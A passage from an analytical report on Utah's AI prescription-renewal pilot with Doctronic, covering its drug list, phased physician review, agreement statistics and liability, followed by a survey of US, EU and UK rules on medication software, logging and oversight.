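Doctronic's procedure is part of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite the word "Draft" in the title, the parties signed the agreement in October 2025. The office can suspend enforcement of some state rules so that companies can test AI products. Patients first verify that they are physically in Utah, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. The other steps come from the agreement.

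| Step | What happens | What stops the renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | An outside company checks who the patient is | The check fails |
| Prescription | She photographs the label or bottle, and software reads her name, the drug and the dose | The software can't read the photo, or the name differs |
| History | Doctronic searches Surescripts, a network that holds dispensing records | A newer prescription has a different dose or schedule |
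| Questions | A chatbot asks why she takes the drug, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests | Her answers conflict or raise a safety concern |
| Decision | The system applies clinical guidelines | The case is complex or falls outside the guidelines |
| Pharmacy | The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI system | The pharmacist refers it to a Doctronic doctor |

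A patient can also ask for a doctor at any point. But if the software can't identify her or read the label, she gets only an email address for technical support.

The system can only approve a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or leave the case to a doctor. It cannot start a medicine or change a dose.

### The drug list

The agreement lists 192 medicines and excludes controlled substances. Becker's Hospital Review says the list excludes injectables and drugs for pain and ADHD, but it includes the pain drugs ibuprofen, naproxen and celecoxib, so the exclusion covers only controlled pain drugs. The list originally also included a headache remedy containing butalbital, a barbiturate that can cause dependence.

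The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) says the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes metformin and statins, and the memorandum explains that kidney tests matter for metformin and liver tests for statins. It also proposes that patients taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic, have a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill.

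Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had raised concerns about several other drugs. In response, the office proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, and adding checks for three drugs that prevent blood clots: apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel. Before each refill, the system would ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke, new interacting medicines and planned procedures, and any "yes" would send the case to a doctor. The patient would also need current laboratory results and a doctor's visit at about 90 days. Ticagrelor, another clot-preventing drug on the list, is not among the drugs named.

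Some of these proposals may not be in force. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists two kinds of changes to the contract, the removal of butalbital and flecainide and a new rule for reducing doctors' review. It does not list extra checks for particular drugs.

### How the doctors' review shrinks

The original agreement has three phases. For the first 250 patients, doctors approve every renewal before the system issues it. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every renewal after the system issues it. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

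The pilot covers 192 drugs, so 250 patients would average little more than one per drug. Under the amended rule, each group of medicines moves to the second phase separately, after 250 prescriptions and with the office's approval. The drug list has nine classes, so if these are the groups, doctors would review 2,250 prescriptions in advance. Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will review only 10% of cases in the second phase, which would be a much weaker check than the agreement's review of every case.

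Doctronic must measure how often its doctors agree with the AI, but the pilot agreement doesn't set a minimum rate for a group to advance.

### What the company must record and report

Doctronic has to log every decision point and make the log available for review. Each month it reports to the state how many requests the AI accepted and denied, how many of each a doctor reviewed, and how often the doctor agreed. It also submits excerpts from a random sample of cases and reports any complaints and any harm it becomes aware of from a renewal.

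That last condition leaves a gap because if a patient goes to hospital with a bleed, neither she nor the hospital may think to tell Doctronic. The agreement also does not specify what the log must contain, such as the model version or the exact questions and answers.

The agreement exempts the AI from a telehealth provider's usual duty to create a medical record and make it available to the patient. Doctronic could therefore keep a full log for the state while the patient's GP has no account of why the AI renewed the drug.

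### The 99.2% figure

Doctronic's proposal cites a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits in which the treatment plan from the company's AI matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Both of the company's founders co-authored the study.

The study tested a different task from renewal. Urgent care clinicians usually have to work out what is causing a new complaint, while a renewal mainly requires checking whether a long-term medicine still suits the patient. The AI and the clinician could also agree and both be wrong, for example by overlooking the same kidney problem.

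The definition of a matching treatment plan seems to have been broad. The AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases. It differed for the other 95 patients, but only four patients had different treatment plans, so at least 91 had matching plans despite different diagnoses. Some conditions do have similar treatments, but a broad definition of "aligned" would also produce this result.

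### The first five months

In May 2026, Utah published results from the pilot itself. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the percentages, which are roughly as follows for every 100 requests.

| AI's recommendation | First doctor's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 66 |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 6 |
| Pass to a doctor | Agreed | 19 |
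| Pass to a doctor | Thought this overcautious | 9 |

The first doctor therefore agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. A second doctor reviewed the other 9%, and Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two supported renewal in 97% of cases. The 97% figure is biased upwards because the second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first had disagreed, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it.

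A fairer figure would include objections from either doctor. The first objected to 9% of the recommended renewals and both objected to 3%, so only the first objected to the other 6%. If the second had reviewed every case and objected as often, only the second would have objected to a further 6%, and both doctors would have supported about 85% of the renewals.

*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, reports that doctors agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. Second reviews limited to disputed cases cannot establish this, because they leave out the easy cases on which two doctors would usually agree.

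The doctors also based their decisions on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a recent fall, a doctor might approve the renewal, which would count as agreeing with the AI. The doctors worked for Doctronic, and seeing the AI's recommendation may have influenced them. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, states that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated the disagreements between its AI and its doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. These results are encouraging for a system under full review, but they do not support co-founder Adam Oskowitz's claim, quoted in Becker's Hospital Review, that the AI is "infinitely safer than a human doctor".

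### What 250 clean reviews would show

Suppose doctors review 250 renewals in one group and find no errors. By the rule of three, the true error rate is probably below 3/250, or 1.2%, provided the doctors notice every error. At a rate of 1.2%, 10,000 renewals would include 120 errors.

For drugs with rare but serious harms, this is weak evidence. If one blood-thinner renewal in 1,000 led to a serious bleed that a better decision would have prevented, the chance of seeing no such case in 250 renewals would be 0.999²⁵⁰, or about 78%. Even if such a case occurred, the doctor might not know, because the review takes place before the patient takes the medicine.

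Results for a whole group can also obscure differences between its drugs. The class of drugs that prevent clots has five members, including aspirin and rivaroxaban. If 230 of its 250 renewals were for aspirin and 20 for rivaroxaban, finding no errors would leave an upper bound of about 14% on the error rate for rivaroxaban.

Later sampling would be slow to find a rare error. If the system issued 1,000 renewals a month and doctors reviewed 10% of them, they would find a one-in-1,000 error about once every ten months. Doctronic could gain more certainty by reviewing every renewal of the most dangerous drugs for longer and reducing review of antihistamines sooner.

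Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the cases that doctors thought it had referred to them unnecessarily. That might help patients, but the tuned version would approve cases that the earlier one sent to a doctor, so the count of 250 should restart, as after any other update.

### The case for easier renewals

One argument for the pilot is that it could keep people from running out of medicine. Medical Economics (2026) quotes a supporter's example of someone who needs blood-pressure tablets, can't get an appointment for three weeks, and skips doses, which raises the risk of a stroke. The office's memorandum cites an estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. Doctronic charges $4 for a renewal and is available at any hour.

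The office also cites an estimate that 125,000 deaths a year in the US are associated with patients not taking medicines as prescribed. Renewals could prevent only some of these, since people also stop because of side effects or cost. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, but his figure includes people who can't afford the drug.

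A fair comparison for the pilot is the current renewal process, which may fall well short of a full review. The office describes clinics where a covering doctor works through a queue of requests and gives each one little attention, though it acknowledges that precise national data are lacking. Pharmacists in Utah can already dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug, usually for 30 days, without the prescriber's approval. The AI's questions could make a renewal safer if a hurried doctor would have approved it without asking any.

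The office acknowledges that the comparison has limits. A pharmacist talks to the patient in person and may know her, and an emergency doctor can examine her. Her medical history also matters most in long-term treatment, because the right dose may depend on how her kidney function or blood pressure has changed.

There is still little evidence of benefit. At three months, the office had anecdotes about multilingual support and convenience but no robust data. It could learn more by randomly assigning patients to Doctronic or to the usual process and comparing missed doses, emergency visits and time to renewal.

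### Missed symptoms and misuse

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that a clinician must reassess the dose, side effects and interactions at each refill, and that patients may otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day. Officials pointed out in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was reviewing every renewal and that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch. The doctor's review is a good reason not to stop the current phase, but it does not address the board's objection to later phases, in which the AI would act first. The office has since set up a joint working group with the board.

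Other clinicians give examples of what an AI could miss. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News in *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that a patient may mention a headache or rash when she asks for a renewal, and a clinician has to judge whether the drug caused it. A commentator in Drug Topics (2026) notes that Doctronic's system can't measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, but a pharmacist can. The American College of Physicians says a refill request may be a chance to spot a worsening condition.

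An incomplete history makes these problems worse. Suppose the 76-year-old man whose clinic stopped his apixaban because of bleeding still has the old bottle and asks Doctronic for more. His name would match the label, and Surescripts would show no newer prescription with a different dose. The reason for stopping is in the clinic's letter, which the system may not have. He would be safe only if he mentioned the bleed or the system asked about it, and the system then stopped the renewal.

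The office considered requiring access to the patient's full health record, or a video call with a doctor for those without one. It instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to choose one of these and record why anyone declines. A requirement would exclude some of the people who have the most trouble seeing a doctor. But the AI has the least information about patients with no accessible record.

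The American Medical Association's chief executive, John Whyte, warns of serious risks to patients and doctors if AI works without a physician's input. Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that critics also worry that people with addictions could manipulate the system. Excluding controlled drugs removes most of the incentive to do so. According to the office's status page, an outside team tried to defeat the safeguards and found potential vulnerabilities, but the office considers harm to ordinary users unlikely.

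### Who is responsible for a mistake

Utah's licensing division agreed not to take action against Doctronic for using AI to authorise renewals. The agreement does not prevent a patient from suing. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds the AI to the same standard as a doctor, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

When the office reviewed Doctronic's terms of service, it found a clause stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". Another capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the first clause and exempting renewals from the cap. Its FAQ now states that participating companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

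Every renewal also carries a licensed doctor's name, which the office presents as a guarantee of accountability. But under the agreement, the division will not discipline a doctor who serves only as the named prescriber and never deals with the patient. A patient could still sue that doctor, but the state has given up one of its own ways of holding the doctor accountable.

The commentary *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) credits the pilot with meaningful safeguards. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor who sits on Utah's healthcare AI advisory group, finds the contract unclear about Doctronic's responsibility for injuries. She also warns that major changes to an accepted tool may get less scrutiny than the tool did at the start. Pavelle already hopes to add injectable diabetes and weight-loss drugs if the system proves safe.

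Because a state cannot waive federal law, Doctronic depends partly on the continued restraint of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that neither state nor federal law technically allows AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. In January, the FDA had declined to comment and described the matter as outside its remit. Its former chief counsel, Lowell Schiller, told Politico that the agency might defer to the states or later decide that the technology needs FDA authorisation.

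### Newer pilots and other states

Utah has expanded the programme despite the board's objections. It had already approved Legion Health, which renews psychiatric medicines but not antipsychotics or benzodiazepines. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion's system must pass a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy. On 5 October 2026, the state announced three more pilots. In one, August AI will renew long-term medicines for stable adults, and in another, Expect Fitness will plan pelvic floor therapy.

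The third, Nolla Health, goes further than Doctronic because its AI can start a treatment. The AI scores acne from photographs of the face and chooses from eight creams and gels (HealthDay, *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State*, 2026). Doctors review the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance. Even if they find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, but the likely side effects are dryness, redness and peeling.

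Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that Nolla's agreement also requires the AI to match the reviewing doctors in at least 95% of cases and never miss a condition under which it must stop. Doctronic's 91% would fail the 95% threshold and its 97% would pass, so an agreement has to define what counts as a match as well as set the percentage.

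Doctronic's 12-month term ended in October 2026. The office may grant an extension, but none appears in its FAQ, which already covers the October pilots.

Other states could follow Utah. Doctronic has held talks with officials in Texas, Arizona and Missouri. Texas, Arizona and Delaware already have frameworks for suspending rules during trials, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. In Congress, Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let developers of any AI, not just prescribing systems, seek waivers from federal rules for up to ten years. About 40 states have passed laws on how healthcare providers may use AI, Holland & Knight reports, so a company that wants to operate nationally would face very different rules from state to state.

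### Which parts of a renewal are bounded

A renewal has a narrow output, but some of the questions behind it are open-ended.

| Question | Can someone check the answer? |
|---|---|
| Is this the patient named on the label? | Yes |
| Is the drug on the permitted list? | Yes |
| Does the dose match the latest prescription? | Yes, if the dispensing record is complete |
| Does the drug interact with her other medicines? | Mostly, if the list of medicines is complete |
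| Are her blood pressure and kidney function acceptable? | Yes, but only with recent measurements |
| Is her new headache a side effect? | Often not without an examination |
| Should she still be taking the drug? | Often not, and two doctors may disagree |

Fixed rules could handle the first three questions and much of the fourth. For the fifth, the state could require a recent result, as it proposed for chlorthalidone. The last two resemble the medication reviews that an LLM handled poorly in the NHS study.

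The proposed questions about bleeding could limit that judgement. The AI would not have to decide whether a patient's bruising matters, because any bruising would send her to a doctor. This would narrow the task but give doctors more cases, and the system already passes on 28% of requests. The approach also depends on the patient, who may not recognise a symptom or may play it down to get her tablets.

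The pilot records decisions better than their consequences. If Doctronic keeps the log it promised, an investigator could reconstruct what the patient answered and why the system approved the renewal. The log would not include whether the patient later had a fall, a bleed or a stroke. To find that out, the state would have to compare renewals with hospital admissions over the following months, including for patients who never complained.

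## What regulators and professional bodies require

Utah waived some of its rules so that Doctronic could renew prescriptions, but most companies must follow existing rules. Which rules apply depends mainly on what a tool is for and who uses it, as three examples show. A directions transcriber, such as MEDIC, turns a prescriber's text into label wording, which pharmacy staff approve. A discrepancy finder compares a patient's medication lists and shows a pharmacist the differences. A dose recommender suggests a dose to a doctor, using details such as the patient's weight and kidney function.

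### The US test for decision support

In the US, the FDA normally regulates software intended for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes decision support software from this category if it meets four criteria. The criteria are part of the statute, and the FDA explains them in non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026).

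| To avoid being a device, the software must | What this means for medicines |
|---|---|
| Not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or sensors | It can use a single blood glucose result, but not the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor |
| Display or analyse medical information | It can use diagnoses, laboratory results and a drug's official labelling |
| Support or give recommendations to a health professional | It can list suitable drugs for a doctor, but cannot advise a patient |
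| Let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation | An interaction alert should link to an up-to-date source, such as the drug's labelling |

Under the fourth criterion, the professional must be able to decide without relying primarily on the software. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language who the tool is for, what information it needs, how it works and how well it performed in testing. For each patient, the output should show the relevant facts and point out any that are missing or unexpected. One of the agency's examples is software that ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies. It fails the criterion because the doctor can't read the full studies or see which ones best match the patient.

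According to Hooper Lundy, software previously had to offer a list of treatments to stay outside device regulation. Under the 2026 guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One example is a tool that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Such a tool may still legally be a device, and the FDA could change its enforcement policy without a new law.

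The agency also now considers a decision's urgency under the fourth criterion instead of the third, reasoning that a hurried professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. The law firm Covington concludes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the overall approach is the same and that the FDA still has not made clear which decisions count as time-critical.

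### Three tools under the FDA's criteria

The guidance has no example of a directions transcriber. A tool that only restates the prescriber's text makes no recommendation, so its developer can argue that it is not decision support. That argument is weaker if the tool fills in a missing frequency or warns that a dose is too high. The tool might then have to meet all four criteria, including the one about its users. The FDA counts pharmacists as health professionals, but its definition does not mention pharmacy technicians, who are often the first to see a transcriber's suggestions.

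The discrepancy finder has the clearest route out of device regulation. The FDA's list of functions that can fall outside it includes interaction and allergy alerts and notices that prevent duplicate prescriptions (for example, medication reconciliation). The pharmacist must still be able to review the basis of each notice. The table of sources for the man whose clinic had stopped his apixaban would meet much of this requirement, because it gave the date of each source and showed that the search of his GP's record had failed.

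The status of a dose recommender depends on its design.

| Design | Probable status |
|---|---|
| Offers a doctor several doses based on today's kidney test, with the labelling that supports each | Not a device |
| Gives one dose when only one is clinically appropriate | The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules |
| Gives one dose when several would be reasonable | Device |
| Adjusts insulin using a continuous glucose monitor | Device |
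| Identifies probable digoxin poisoning and recommends the antidote | Device |
| Calculates a mealtime insulin dose for a patient to take | Device |

The digoxin and mealtime insulin tools are the FDA's own examples, and the other rows are based on its reasoning. An LLM would have particular trouble meeting the fourth criterion, because tests by Afolabi and colleagues suggest that the reason it gives for a dose may not be what produced the dose. A developer could more easily defend software that looks up the dose in the drug's labelling and shows the relevant line.

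A tool can meet the fourth criterion even if no one has shown that clinicians check its recommendations. In the experiment by Lyell and colleagues, wrong alerts misled the students even though they had a drug reference. The FDA discusses automation bias and suggests that some developers may need to test whether users can review the basis of a recommendation, but it does not require every developer to do so.

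The criterion also doesn't require software to keep a record. A discrepancy finder could show its sources clearly and fall outside the FDA's oversight, but still delete everything when the pharmacist closes the screen.

### Transparency rules for US health records

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a voluntary certification programme for electronic health records, but providers need certified systems to avoid cuts to their Medicare payments. In 2024, 99% of hospitals reported having a certified system, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

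Until now, developers have had to supply details of any predictive AI tool that comes with a certified system. ONC compared these details to a "model card", according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). ONC proposed dropping this requirement in December 2025, and the change is now final. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5, was due for publication on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December.

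National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) describes several changes that affect medication tools. The rule removes 14 of the 60 certification criteria; ONC had proposed removing 34.

| Subject | What HTI-5 changes |
|---|---|
| Predictive decision support | Developers no longer have to supply model-card details or manage the tool's risks as a condition of certification |
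| Interaction and allergy checks | The rule no longer names them, but medicines and allergies remain among the data that decision support must handle |
| Reconciliation | The software no longer has to display data from two sources at the same time |
| Safety of the design | Developers attest to it instead of testing the finished design with users and reporting the results |

The change to reconciliation matters for a tool that finds discrepancies between medication lists, because a pharmacist can check a discrepancy more easily when she sees both lists side by side. Developers can keep the side-by-side display, but a hospital that wants it should require it in the contract.

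ONC's decision on model cards was based partly on developers' reports that few clinicians engaged with them. Hospitals and clinicians objected that removing standard disclosures leaves them to vet AI tools themselves, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). Both points could be right, because a pharmacist deciding whether the hospital should buy a tool might closely read a model card that a busy doctor may never open. ONC may return to AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6.

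ONC had also proposed to remove the privacy and security criteria, which include tamper-resistant logs and audit reports, but HTI-5 keeps them. Alabama HIMSS, a health IT association, says certified decision-support software must meet them from 1 January 2028. Its summary predates HTI-5, but the final rule left the relevant framework in place, so the date probably still applies.

None of these rules covers a directions transcriber that a pharmacy buys separately from a certified record system.

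### Audit rules for patient data and controlled drugs

The main US health privacy law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). Its security standards, set out in eCFR's *Technical safeguards*, bind healthcare providers, insurers and the contractors that handle patient data for them. The audit standard, quoted in Code of Federal Regulations (2020), requires all of them to "record and examine activity" in systems that contain or use electronic patient data, so they must review their logs as well as keep them.

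HHS's *January 2017 Cyber Newsletter* (2017) explains that an audit trail covers the activity of both users and software. The HIPAA standard doesn't specify what each entry must contain, so a hospital could comply by logging that a pharmacist opened a record at 10:42, without saving the AI's output or the model version. HIPAA requires organisations to keep certain documents for six years, but it's unclear whether this includes routine system logs.

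The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) has more specific rules for electronic prescriptions of controlled drugs such as oxycodone. Pharmacy software must log each time a prescription is received, annotated, altered or deleted, and any change in who has access. Each entry includes the time, the type of event, the person responsible and whether the action succeeded (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014).

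The DEA also requires people to act on the log. Prescribing software must analyse it at least once a day and report any listed events. If one of these events may have compromised a prescription record, the responsible person must tell the software provider and the DEA within one business day, according to FindLaw's *Additional requirements for internal application audits*. Pharmacies must also run daily audits. Doctors may prescribe controlled drugs electronically only with software that meets the DEA's requirements, and an independent auditor or certification body checks that it does.

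These rules target theft and forgery. Suppose a transcription model changes "every 12 hours" to "every 2 hours" on an oxycodone label, and a technician accepts it. The log might show an authorised person making a successful change, which would not trigger an incident report. An investigator could compare the label with the original prescription, which the DEA requires someone to archive, but might still not know whether the model or the technician made the mistake. The DEA's rules would not apply to the invented pharmacy's methotrexate error, because methotrexate isn't a controlled drug.

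### The EU's AI Act and device law

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. An AI tool that is itself a medical device is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for treatment decisions falls in class IIa or higher, which requires such an assessment. The class rises to IIb or III if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. Software that recommends doses would therefore be high-risk.

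A discrepancy finder is harder to classify. In a 2017 case brought by the French trade association Snitem and Philips France, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect contraindications, interactions and excessive doses. Interaction alerts that can avoid device regulation in the US are therefore devices in the EU. Software that only displays two medication lists probably isn't a device, but it would become one if it also checked the lists for dangerous combinations. A directions transcriber that only restates the text could fall outside device regulation for reasons similar to those in the US.

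The AI Act also excludes software that only follows rules written by people. A discrepancy finder that compares coded lists by fixed rules might be a medical device without being an AI system. If a model extracted the entries first, the Act could apply.

Four articles of the Act bear most directly on oversight and records.

| Article | Duty for high-risk systems |
|---|---|
| 12 | The system must automatically log events that help people identify risks and monitor its operation |
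| 14 | The developer must design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it |
| 19 | The developer keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 26 | The hospital follows the instructions, assigns trained people with the authority to oversee the system, monitors it, and keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |

Article 12 does not specify which details a medication tool must log. A medication error can take years to cause visible harm, and by then the developer and the hospital may have lawfully deleted the logs, since they must keep them for only six months unless another law requires longer. Article 14's requirement on automation bias may achieve little by itself, because warnings and training did not prevent the errors in the experiments with students and physicians.

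These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists directly, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, including medical devices. The later date applies to a dose recommender, but its developer can't wait until 2028 to have the tool assessed, because device law already applies.

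The Act may change again. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which these duties would not apply to them directly. Developers should therefore check the current text before designing logs around Article 12.

### Device classes and safety standards in the UK

Great Britain's device regulations put most medical AI software in class I, the lowest risk class, where companies certify their own products. *Complex and largely uncharted*, published in The Pharmaceutical Journal in January 2026, reports that class I includes Titan, a pharmacy system that uses AI for clinical checks. Titan's maker says it automates around 80% of the dispensing process. Hadi Shahidipour, a regulatory specialist who works with NHS England, says the technical files for class I devices range from "very good" to "non-existent".

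The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency planned to update the rules in 2026. Some products could move to a higher class and need an independent audit. For now, a company might be able to certify its own dose recommender in Great Britain but need an outside assessment to sell it in the EU.

The NHS in England also has two clinical safety standards for health software, whether or not it is a medical device. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that uses the product. Each must appoint a clinical safety officer who is a registered clinician, and produce a plan, a hazard log and a report with the argument that the product is safe enough.

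For a directions transcriber, one hazard would be a label with daily directions for a weekly drug. The manufacturer would record possible causes, such as software that drops text after a slash, along with the safeguards and the remaining risk. It would have to repeat the assessment when it changed the product. A repeat assessment could have caught the faulty update to the invented pharmacy's tidying rules if someone had thought to test directions containing a slash. The hazard log lists what might go wrong, so it does not replace a record of individual outputs.

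Pharmacists have less guidance of their own. When The Pharmaceutical Journal published its article, the General Pharmaceutical Council, which regulates the profession, had issued nothing on AI. The Royal Pharmaceutical Society, the professional body, had published recommendations in January 2025 and wanted digital and AI skills to become a core competency. It said the regulator would cover the use of AI in future standards.

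### Recommendations from pharmacy organisations

US professional bodies mostly give general advice about AI. NABP, the association of state pharmacy boards, recommends pharmacist oversight because staff may trust AI outputs too much, and it warns about privacy and biased data. It doesn't specify how a pharmacist should check an output or what a pharmacy should record. In a 2020 statement, the American Society of Health-System Pharmacists (ASHP) called for pharmacists to help choose, test and monitor AI tools.

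Advice from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) predates LLMs but is easier to turn into software. ISMP has long recommended that prescribing systems default to a weekly schedule for oral methotrexate and stop any daily order until the person placing it confirms a suitable reason, such as cancer treatment. A pharmacy could apply the same check to a transcriber's output, and it would have blocked the invented "once daily" label.

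ISMP also publishes a list of error-prone abbreviations. It includes "MTX", which people can mistake for another cancer drug, mitoxantrone, and the slash, which can look like the number 1. The invented prescription contained both. A developer could use the list to choose test cases or to decide when a transcriber should abstain.

### Where the rules leave gaps

The rules that make things easier for narrow tools are mostly different from the rules that require records.

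| Rules | Advantage for a narrow tool | What someone must record |
|---|---|---|
| FDA criteria | The tool may fall outside device regulation | Nothing about individual outputs |
| US certification | None | Security events in certified systems |
| HIPAA | None | System activity, in unspecified detail |
| DEA rules | None | Changes to controlled-drug prescriptions |
| EU device law and AI Act | The tool may avoid the high-risk duties | Events in high-risk systems, from August 2028 |
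| NHS safety standards | Fewer hazards to assess | Hazards and safeguards |

A directions transcriber benefits from being narrow, but the methotrexate case shows that a narrow tool can fall outside many of the rules. The FDA's device rules and the AI Act's high-risk duties probably wouldn't apply to the tool, and the DEA's rules don't cover the drug. HIPAA would require some record of activity, but not necessarily the text the model received, which revealed the cause in this case. Regulators have treated simple tasks as low-risk, which is reasonable for most medicines.

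Regulation has a larger gap when staff use general-purpose chatbots informally. Device law depends largely on what the maker intends a product for, and most chatbots are not sold for choosing doses. If a pharmacist asked one whether two drugs interact, without identifying the patient, HIPAA would not cover the question and the pharmacy's software would have no record of it. If she included the patient's name and the chatbot's maker had no suitable contract with the pharmacy, she would probably breach HIPAA. A hospital can ban such use, but an approved chatbot that saves each exchange to the patient's record might give staff less reason to use another one in secret.

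The rules for patients' own use of AI are also unsettled. The FDA treats decision support for patients and caregivers as a device, but its 2026 guidance leaves the details to older policies. Covington lists consumer-facing tools among the subjects the agency failed to address. It is therefore unclear how the rules apply to a general chatbot that tells someone whether to take another ibuprofen tablet.

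Vendors may also hold the only detailed logs. The AI Act requires a hospital to keep only the logs it controls, and HIPAA gives it no general right to inspect a vendor's prompts and model versions. Legal 500 reports that providers who commented on HTI-5 warned that vendors could charge extra for features once certification no longer required them. A hospital needs a contract that gives it copies of each output and its version details, sets how long the vendor keeps them, and requires notice before any update. The contract should also cover what happens to the logs if the vendor is sold or closes.

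### Who is liable when a reviewed output causes harm

Courts have decided few cases about AI in healthcare, so liability depends mostly on general law. In the US, a patient who sues a pharmacist or doctor usually has to show that the professional fell below the standard of a reasonably careful peer and that this caused the harm. Professionals who use an AI tool still have to meet that standard. Their employer, such as a pharmacy or hospital, will often be liable too.

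The FDA's fourth criterion may strengthen a vendor's defence. To stay outside device regulation, the vendor has to design its tool so that professionals rely on their own judgement, and it can later argue that the pharmacist made the decision. The patient can reply that the software was defective or that the vendor failed to warn users about a known weakness. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that full FDA approval of a device in the highest-risk class blocks many claims under state law, but a vendor whose software the FDA has never reviewed lacks that protection.

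In England, NHS guidance from April 2025 on AI note-taking tools describes liability as "complex and largely uncharted, with limited case law to provide clarity". The Pharmaceutical Journal reports that responsibility may fall on the NHS trust or GP practice if no one else is clearly liable or the supplier has too little insurance. These organisations have a duty to patients that they can't delegate. NHS Scotland advises organisations to define liability in their contracts. The journal also cites researchers who warn that clinicians could become a "liability sink", taking the blame for faults in a system they did not design.

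The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, makes it easier to sue software companies. It treats software as a product, and a court can order a company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court can presume that the product was defective, so missing logs could weaken a vendor's defence. National law still governs claims that a pharmacist or doctor was negligent.

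In a claim over the invented methotrexate label, the log's record of the pharmacist's five-second approval would also help the patient prove negligence. If a vendor had supplied the faulty update, the pharmacy might recover some of the compensation from the vendor, depending on their contract. If the pharmacy wrote the tidying rules, it would probably pay all the compensation itself.
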